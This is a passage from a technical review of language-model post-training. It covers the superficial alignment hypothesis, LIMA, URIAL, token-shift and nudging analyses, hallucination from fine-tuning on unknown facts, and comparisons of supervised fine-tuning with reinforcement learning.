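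The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the training that follows pretraining. According to the hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and the later training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

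Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Zhou and colleagues collected the other systems' answers in April 2023, and all these systems are long out of date. A more lasting result is that LIMA usually beat a model that Zhou and colleagues had tuned from the same base on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

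"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to test which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training data for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point. Training on the varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, although the two sites also differ in other ways. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the ratings.

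The original model, fine-tuned only on single exchanges, often lost track in conversation. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set and trained the model again. The share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They concluded that the model had already learned to hold a conversation during pretraining.

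Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model conversation from nothing. But the hypothesis also implies that more examples would add little except format, and the success of a small set cannot establish that. Zhou and colleagues mostly measured whether people or ChatGPT liked the answers. They also admitted that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer.

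### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed even more from the training data. In their first experiment, they deleted the instructions from the LIMA examples and trained only on the responses, so the model never learned which response belonged to which instruction. In the second, they kept the instructions but used a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. They then gave each model general instructions, and a language model compared its responses with those of a model tuned on LIMA in the normal way.

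The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won. Equal quality would give 50%.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

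Training on responses alone was nearly as good as ordinary instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that a base model already links instructions to suitable responses but gives those responses too little probability to produce them. To test this, they measured how often a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. Training on responses makes responses in general more likely, and the model then produces one that suits the instruction because it already links the two.

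More surprisingly, a model trained only on poems wrote an ordinary explanation when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics used the style of its training data for similar problems, but in most other answers the only trace of that style was four hash signs and a number at the end. Chess was the exception among the narrow tasks, and the model trained on it answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

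They also obtained some instruction following without any training, by combining the Llama base model with three handwritten rules. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repeated tokens and changed the probabilities of 15 particular words. This rule-based model won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one rule cut this to between 10% and 16%. Quite simple changes can therefore make a model give a recognisable answer instead of continuing the text. The result is weaker evidence that such changes can produce good answers, since the rule-based model still lost about three-quarters of the comparisons.

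Both base models have 7 billion parameters, yet training on a single task improved their answers to different kinds of requests. The harm Wei and colleagues saw at 8 billion parameters is therefore unlikely to be a general property of small models, though they measured accuracy on academic tasks rather than preference.

These results would be less surprising if the pretraining text contained instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they also tested OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any, and the two models behaved alike. Even so, web text contains many questions with answers. Newer base models are often deliberately trained on instruction data, so the same experiment on a current model would be harder to interpret.

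Chatterjee and colleagues trained some models to predict only the prompts, not the responses, and in many cases these also followed instructions better than the base model. A model tuned for one narrow job may therefore still answer many other kinds of requests, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test such a model for safety as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Where more examples keep helping

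Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that earlier tests had mostly measured conversational style. They trained models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that need several steps. They then measured performance on benchmarks. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

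P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually, but the formula fitted the results over the range tested.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error, to separate format from reasoning. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and hardly changed afterwards, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 mathematical problems and 2,700 multi-step questions. In mathematics, they found that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors (R² = 0.98) more closely than formatting errors (R² = 0.93). That difference means little with so few models in the comparison, and the continued fall in reasoning errors is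 better evidence.

They also compared the two kinds of measurement. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. Its judgments evidently depended more on whether an answer was chatty and well presented than on whether it was correct.

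On questions that need several steps, preference agreed with accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on that task by 57% to 20%, and that copy was also more accurate, by 36% to 21%. But the mathematics result explains much of the dispute about LIMA. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT rate helpfulness and found no benefit from extra examples, while Raghavendra and colleagues counted correct answers and found a steady benefit.

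The training data differed as well. Zhou and colleagues added more answers of the same general kind, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues trained each model on the kind of problem they later tested it on. The second study shows that examples of a task can greatly improve performance on that task, but not that 7,500 mathematical problems make a model better at following unfamiliar requests, which was the original aim of instruction tuning.

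In a broader comparison, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned five models on LIMA, on 52,000 Alpaca examples and on 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2, a mixture that draws on FLAN among other sources. They averaged scores on five benchmarks, some of which test knowledge and reasoning and others conversation. With the standard loss, LIMA gave the lowest average for every model. For Mistral-7B, the averages were 52.3 with LIMA, 53.2 with Alpaca and 63.7 with Tülu-v2.

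Differences in training length and content, as well as size, could have affected the results. The LIMA models were trained for five epochs in batches of 64, or only about 80 weight updates, whereas the Tülu-v2 models received more than 2,300. The sets also differ in content, and one of the five models did better with Alpaca than with the larger Tülu-v2. The results are evidence against using LIMA alone as a general recipe, but they do not isolate the effect of the number of examples.

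Studies differ widely on how much data a model needs before more examples add little. In *SFT-TA* (2025), models fine-tuned to find themes in text improved little beyond about 300 examples. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned most of an information-extraction task from a quarter of the training data and improved only modestly with the rest.

Other tasks need far more examples. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model that repairs software over many steps. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the training set grew from nothing to 60,000 samples, with smaller gains beyond 48,000. It also needed fewer steps, about 94 on average instead of 115. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) is about models that find the right button or field on a screen. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 29.8% with 100,000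 examples to 58.2% with 700,000, and was still rising.

The contrast makes sense if a dataset's usefulness depends on how much new information it contains rather than on how many examples it has. Three hundred examples may cover most of what a narrow text task requires, but screens vary widely in layout, and near-duplicates had been removed from the screen dataset. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) support this view in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. They found that simple measures of how many subjects a dataset covers and how much information each example holds explained most of the variation in held-out loss. Zhou and colleagues' result also fits, since adding more Stack Exchange answers increased quantity without adding much variety.

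These results do not settle whether the extra examples create an ability or make an existing one easier to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the dispute has lasted partly because its terms were never defined. Supporters of the hypothesis have pointed to small training sets, small changes to the weights and the power of good prompts, which are different claims. The paper instead considers the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help. If that program is long, a user has to supply a lot of information to get that score from the model.

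For two recent model families, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, the paper finds that pretraining makes strong performance reachable, but sometimes only with a long program, and that later training makes it reachable with a much shorter one. On this account, both sides are partly right. The ability is in some sense present before tuning, but bringing it out may take a lot of information, which thousands of demonstrations can supply. Direct measurements of which token predictions change during tuning provide another kind of evidence.

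### Facts the model did not know

Some of the facts in demonstrations will be new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on such facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct across all ten sets, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

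They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate questions was best, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the set, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen, with the largest drops where the share of unknown facts was high.

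A simple equation described the results quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and u is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are known and the model has learned all of those and a tenth of the unknown ones, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.1%. If it then learns the rest, the prediction drops to 36.4%. A similar equation with smaller coefficients fitted the results for questions about types of fact absent from the training set.

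The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. Accuracy on the facts that the base model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues use wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination, which means confidently stating falsehoods. Their questions have one short answer each, so the experiment doesn't measure how often long answers contain invented details.

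Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. This supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because fine-tuning worked best when it made existing knowledge more reliable. Repeating a small dataset for many epochs can help with worked reasoning, but with unfamiliar facts it causes the overfitting that Gekhman and colleagues observed.

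Later studies offer explanations for the effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two of them. Sun and colleagues found that a model that had learned a new fact gave the words of the answer a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the manner of the unfamiliar examples in its training set, so it tends to guess confidently if those examples all have confident, specific answers. The 2025 paper treats the basic effect as established and separates types of knowledge and task that earlier experiments had mixed together.

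Raghavendra and colleagues also studied new knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They wrote two questions about each event, one about the fact itself and one that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023. They fine-tuned the base model on the events, and did the same with a copy they had first trained to reason in steps. The base model then answered 37% of the two-step questions correctly, and the copy answered 55%.

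They take this as a sign that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. The starting scores weaken that reading. The base model started at 12% and the trained copy at 27%, so training on the events added nearly the same amount to each, 25 and 28 points. The difference was much larger when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it, with the base model reaching 34% and the trained copy 71%. The training in reasoning mainly helped the model use facts given in the prompt. Invented details about the events remained a major source of error in both models after fine-tuning.

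Whether a fact is unknown depends on the model, so a dataset that suits a large model may contain many facts unknown to a smaller one. Specialists' answers are especially likely to contain such facts. Developers who want to use those answers can test the base model on the facts before fine-tuning, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and leave out the ones it never gets right. Alternatively, they can stop training early.

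## Measurements inside models before and after tuning

A base model and its tuned version normally share an architecture and a vocabulary, so researchers can give both the same text and compare their predictions. They can also compare activations, the numbers a network computes while making a prediction. Training experiments such as LIMA showed how few examples can change a model's behaviour, and direct comparisons add detail about which predictions change and how much of the network has to change with them.

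### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, choosing its most probable token at each step. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and found the rank it gave the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token was also the base model's first choice, marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it was lower.

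For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. The chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but the shifted share was just as low for two models that had only supervised fine-tuning.

Most shifted tokens set the style of an answer, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or were part of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, nearly all the tokens giving the breed's name, weight and length were unshifted. The base model could also produce the answer when given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The". Shifts were largest at the start of answers and shrank later.

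For these figures, the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's answer up to that point. The high agreement therefore means that the base model can usually continue a good answer when given the beginning. The two models wouldn't necessarily write similar answers, because the base model on its own would choose a different token after four or five words on average, and from then on it would be continuing a different text.

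The share of shifted tokens is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, much the same as for Lin and colleagues' chat models, although the training had a different purpose. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed fewer tokens.

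Small differences in such averages can matter in long answers. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a base model with a reference model on reasoning problems at five levels of difficulty. The base model's first choice was among the reference model's top three 99.17% of the time at the easiest level and 97.78% at the hardest. At those rates, it would fall outside the top three about 8 times in a 1,000-token solution at the easiest level and about 22 times at the hardest.

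### The same behaviour from a prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens containing general instructions and three example exchanges. The example answers address the question in a friendly tone, use numbered points where useful, and end with a short summary. In one exchange, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and practical advice instead of a bare refusal.

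GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and no examples, 3.18 with examples in a plain style, and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt. Its tuned chat version averaged 4.47. Stronger base models scored slightly higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after tuning, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after tuning.

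Ratings of this kind can depend more on presentation than on correctness, as they did in Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics test. Lin and colleagues found that the open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without tuning, and they say these tasks may still require tuning. Their experiment is good evidence that a base model can adopt an assistant's manner from a page of text, but much weaker evidence about tasks where one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong.

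### Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without changing how its inner layers process the text.

A language model's last step multiplies the final activations h by a matrix W to get the logits. The researchers kept every other layer of the Llama-2 base model fixed and learned only an addition to this matrix, ΔW, so that the logits became

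(W + ΔW)h

ΔW, which changes only the last step of the base model, was chosen by distillation. The altered base model and the chat model received the same text, and training adjusted ΔW to reduce the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. Any gains in the altered model therefore came from the chat model's behaviour.

The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for GSM8K (school math problems), TruthfulQA (whether answers are true and informative) and toxicity (lower is better).

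| Test and model size | Base | Base with URIAL | Base with new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.140 | 0.230 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.226 | 0.324 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity, 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer accounted for all of the improvement in toxicity and in a separate test with harmful requests. Across the two model sizes, it accounted for 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% on GSM8K. The URIAL prompt also removed toxicity, but it brought the 7B model hardly any closer to the chat model in mathematics, so the high ratings that Lin and colleagues reported do not extend to that task.

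Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is not wholly superficial, and they illustrate this with a problem about the price of pastries. The base model added three unit prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. When the researchers gave the base model the chat model's working up to the total, its first choice for the first digit was still 8.

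That digit is only one token in an answer of many dozens, but the answer is wrong without it. Most of the changed tokens are in the wording around the sum. If 6 was the base model's second choice, Lin and colleagues' method would even have classed the digit's position as marginal.

The position of the changes within a response fits the same explanation. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. It removed less of the difference in later tokens, where an answer depends more on combining earlier results.

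The abilities a model gains this way may also be easy to remove. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can undo a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues attached their extracted layer to a model whose safety training had been undone in this way and recovered 88% of the effect of its original tuning.

The percentages depend on the definition of "superficial". The output layer has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so changing it is not a minor adjustment, and some of what it adds may be more than style. The experiment still shows that the base model's activations already contained enough information for most of the improvement. Because the chat model had also gone through RLHF, the figures include the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

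### A few words from a small tuned model

Researchers can also test how much depends on a few tokens by letting a tuned model choose only those tokens. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports that a base model tends to give its top token a low probability at the positions where its tuned version chooses a different one. When Llama-2-70B's top token had a probability below 0.1 on school mathematics problems, the chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time.

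In their method, the large base model writes the answer. Whenever the probability of its most likely next word drops below a threshold, a small tuned model supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. In one test problem, 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a team, 26 were called back, and the model had to work out how many did not make it. Llama-2-70B immediately answered 21. After a small chat model inserted "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the large model worked through the steps and reached 17.

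The small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. The table shows average percentage accuracy on 11 benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Family | Large base | Small tuned | Large base, nudged | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

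The combination did better than either of its parts, so the large base model must have contributed ability that the small model lacked. But Fei and colleagues chose the best-performing threshold for each model family, which favours their method somewhat. Changing a tenth of the tokens raised Llama-2's average by 24 points, so a small share of changed tokens in the token-shift figures does not imply a small effect.

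Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the same technique to study how tuning narrows a model's choices. They measure this with the branching factor

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's answers and N their length in tokens. A model that always had four equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and a model that was always certain would have a factor of 1. Tuned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer, the difference could be as large as 12 against 1.2.

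Yang and colleagues then let Llama-3-70B, a base model, write answers with occasional words from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor fell as it continued. The researchers infer that the base model can already produce predictable, assistant-like answers, and that tuning steers it towards them with openings such as "Sure".

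In a control experiment, replacing the beginning of a text with random tokens made the branching factor jump, but it fell again as the model went on writing, in both base and tuned models. Some narrowing therefore happens in any text that a model continues for long enough, even without tuning. This may also partly explain why Lin and colleagues found smaller shifts towards the end of answers. The nudging result shows that a few words can lead a base model into low-entropy text, but it doesn't show that tuning works by changing only those words.

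A model that chooses among fewer likely tokens is more reliable when tokens are sampled at random. On science and mathematics questions with five worked examples in the prompt, the base Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% under cautious sampling and its tuned version scored 78.5%. When Yang and colleagues sampled from the full range of tokens, the base model fell to 63.5% and the tuned one only to 75.9%. For this model, tuning seems to have added consistency more than knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 gained more from tuning, which raised its score from 54.0% to 63.0% even under cautious sampling.

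The stage of training that causes the most narrowing varies between models. In one openly released series of models, the branching factor on a story-writing task fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with supervised fine-tuning. Yang's (2026) dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reports later values of 2.17 after DPO and 2.19 after PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning also had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, with a drop of 42.3% compared with 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a drop of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

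### A direction for explaining by analogy

Predictions show what a model tends to write, whereas activations may contain information that never affects its output. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for such a case in seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families. One set of prompts asked for a technical explanation of something, and the other asked for an explanation by analogy. Xu averaged the activations at the last prompt token for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

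v = μ(analogy) − μ(literal)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. If the model uses this direction, adding a multiple of v to its activations while it answers a neutral prompt should make analogies more common. This technique is called steering.

In the tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and subtracting the steering direction made analogies worse. Asking the model for an analogy worked better than steering, with a score of 4.54.

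Xu could compute the direction in every base model, but steering results differed. The best scores were 1.36 to 1.88 for the Gemma-2 base models, 2.35 for Llama-3.1 and 2.57 to 3.05 for Qwen-2.5. Qwen-2.5's pretraining included instruction data, while Gemma-2's did not. Xu concludes that the direction is present in all base models and can affect output more in models trained on more instructions.

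The first part of that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because any two sets of prompts with different wording will give some difference between averages. Finding a direction therefore does not show that the model has a skill, let alone uses it.

The second part is uncertain because the Gemma-2 base models hardly follow instructions, which keeps their combined score low regardless of steering. The comparison also uses scores after steering rather than the gain from steering. Qwen-2.5-14B's base model reached 3.05, but its tuned version scored 2.98 without steering, so the base model's score may mostly reflect its ability to answer questions. Xu also lists Llama-3.1 as having no instruction data in pretraining, which leaves its intermediate score unexplained.

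Xu's other measure, the KL divergence between predictions with and without steering, has a similar problem, because a low value doesn't show whether the direction has no effect or the model already uses it. Xu gives the first explanation for the Gemma-2-9B base model, where the divergence stayed at or below 0.018, and the second for the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, where it was 0.004.

### Features that training adds

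Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared many directions at once. They trained one copy of each of two Qwen base models by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, on the same mathematical problems. They then trained a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes two models' activations with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The models share a feature if it contributes equally to reconstructing both models' activations, but if it contributes almost only to reconstructing the tuned model's, training probably introduced it.

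The base model and both tuned copies shared most features. Supervised fine-tuning added many more features that were nearly exclusive to the tuned copy than reinforcement learning did, and it largely removed some of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning caused few changes of either kind.

Shi and colleagues also compared the timing of the changes. They saved each model five times during training and listed its 50 most distinctive features each time. Many features on the first list for supervised fine-tuning were still there at the end, while successive lists for reinforcement learning had almost nothing in common until late in training. They describe supervised fine-tuning as quickly settling on a specialised set of features, and reinforcement learning as a slower adjustment that leaves most of the base model intact. Tests on a Llama model showed the same pattern.

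To see whether features affect behaviour, the researchers collected questions that the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the base model did not. Across five benchmarks, they identified 50 features in the smaller Qwen model and 16 in the larger one that were more active in the trained model on these questions. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Strengthening them in the base models produced correct answers on 12.5% to 56%.

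Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model already had the knowledge but did not normally use it. The first result supports a causal role for the features. The second is harder to interpret because the base model had answered every one of these questions wrong. With four options, switching at random from a wrong answer gives the right one a third of the time, so any disturbance to the model could produce some improvement. The crosscoder may also miss changes that do not fit its list of features.

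The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the fine-tuned copies learned from a teacher model's solutions while the reinforcement-trained copies learned from their own. The specialised features may therefore come from imitating another model's reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions might add fewer of them.

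## Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Recent studies have found that the difference in how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning generalise depends heavily on where the training answers come from and how many the model sees per prompt. A fine-tuned model usually learns from one answer per prompt, written by a person or another model, whereas a model in reinforcement learning samples many answers of its own. The recent studies varied these conditions separately. Many researchers have concluded that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorise its training data while reinforcement learning helps it generalise to new problems. Several experiments support this conclusion, but most of them changed other conditions along with the training objective.

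### Changed rules and unfamiliar tasks

Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model receives four cards and must use each card once in an equation that makes 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. With a king, an 8, a 5 and an ace, 10 + 8 + 5 + 1 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule requires something like (13 − 8) × 5 − 1. In the other task, the model navigated city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions and at test time had to give them as left and right turns.

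Both methods started from the same partly trained model. In the text version of the navigation task, that model's accuracy under the new rule was 80.8%. It rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with further fine-tuning. In the card game, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with fine-tuning. The prompts stated the rule in force, but the fine-tuned models did not use it.

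Chu and colleagues still needed some initial fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning failed on a base model that did not follow the required output format. Their demonstrations all followed one rule and contained no long written reasoning. A model trained on them could do well by always writing 10 for a king. Yu and colleagues describe later methods that vary the prompts in the training set to keep a model from depending on one wording.

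Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar difference with realistic training data. They compared more than 20 published reasoning models and also trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects, while the models trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities.

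Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the fine-tuning half of this result. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B for one epoch on about 20,000 mathematical problems with long worked solutions. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 77.8% to 90.5%. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With one-fifth the learning rate, the IFEval score fell to 40.5% and accuracy on programming problems also dropped.

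Zhao and colleagues attribute fine-tuned models' poor self-correction to the equal weight that the fine-tuning loss gives every token, and they argue that reinforcement learning avoids this problem. Reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt one score, which multiplies both the gradient for the solution and the gradient for the decision to accept or revise it. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the solutions.

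A solution with hundreds of tokens contributes hundreds of terms to the gradient in both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so the number of tokens alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning would teach a model to correct itself and fine-tuning would not. A more obvious difference is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own mistakes and receives a lower score for leaving them in place.

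### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a model forget skills it already has, which is a separate question from whether a newly learned skill transfers. It found that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model, measured by the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one on prompts from the new task. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had changed the model less and caused less forgetting.

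Training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to the original model, as a small example shows. Suppose the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers a total of 0.6. If training keeps only the correct samples, the two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is −log 0.4, or 0.92, the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. Training on demonstrations that always give the less likely correct answer instead moves that answer's probability from 0.1 towards 1. At 1, the model is also always correct, but the divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.30.

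Fine-tuning on the filtered samples would also give the shorter distance, so the objective does not create the difference in this example. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small artificial task. They constructed training labels that solved the task with the least possible change in KL divergence, and fine-tuning on those labels preserved old skills better than reinforcement learning did.

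Developers can apply the same principle to ordinary demonstrations. Yu and colleagues describe methods that train a model on its own correct answers and, where it fails, have it rewrite the reference solution. In another method, a stronger teacher makes the smallest edits that correct the model's attempt. Other methods add a KL penalty to the loss or give more weight to examples that are already easy for the starting model.

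These methods may also limit how much a model learns, as the KL penalty did in the instruction-tuning experiments by Shi, Yang and colleagues. Staying close to the starting model is clearly desirable when that model can already solve the new task some of the time, but less useful when it lacks the skill altogether.

Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of the two methods measure forgetting, often in models that had already been instruction-tuned. Fine-tuning such a model on mathematics can easily disturb the helpful behavior and refusals it learned earlier. A base model has less of this behavior to lose, so it is easier to see whether training on mathematics improves its other abilities.

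### What happens with longer training

Ren and colleagues' one-epoch result changed when they extended training to eight epochs, or 640 weight updates. They repeated the longer run with three random seeds. The solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and an automatic check had confirmed every final answer. The table gives average scores in per cent for mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and following explicit instructions (IFEval).

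| Weight updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

After one epoch, or 80 updates, the model had improved greatly in mathematics and modestly in programming and science, but had become worse on IFEval. By the end of training, it had improved on all four, although its training data contained only mathematics.

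Answer length changed along with accuracy. On the science questions, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The software cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so many answers from early in training probably never reached a conclusion. Part of the dip in accuracy may come from these unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe a model that first copies the length of the teacher's reasoning and only later learns to use it. In one geometry problem, an early version of the model repeatedly wrote that its approach had failed but never found another, while the final version corrected its arithmetic error.

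The recovery also appeared with a constant learning rate, so it is not just an effect of the rate shrinking towards the end of training. Training could still go too far, and scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, with twice the learning rate, no decay and 16 epochs.

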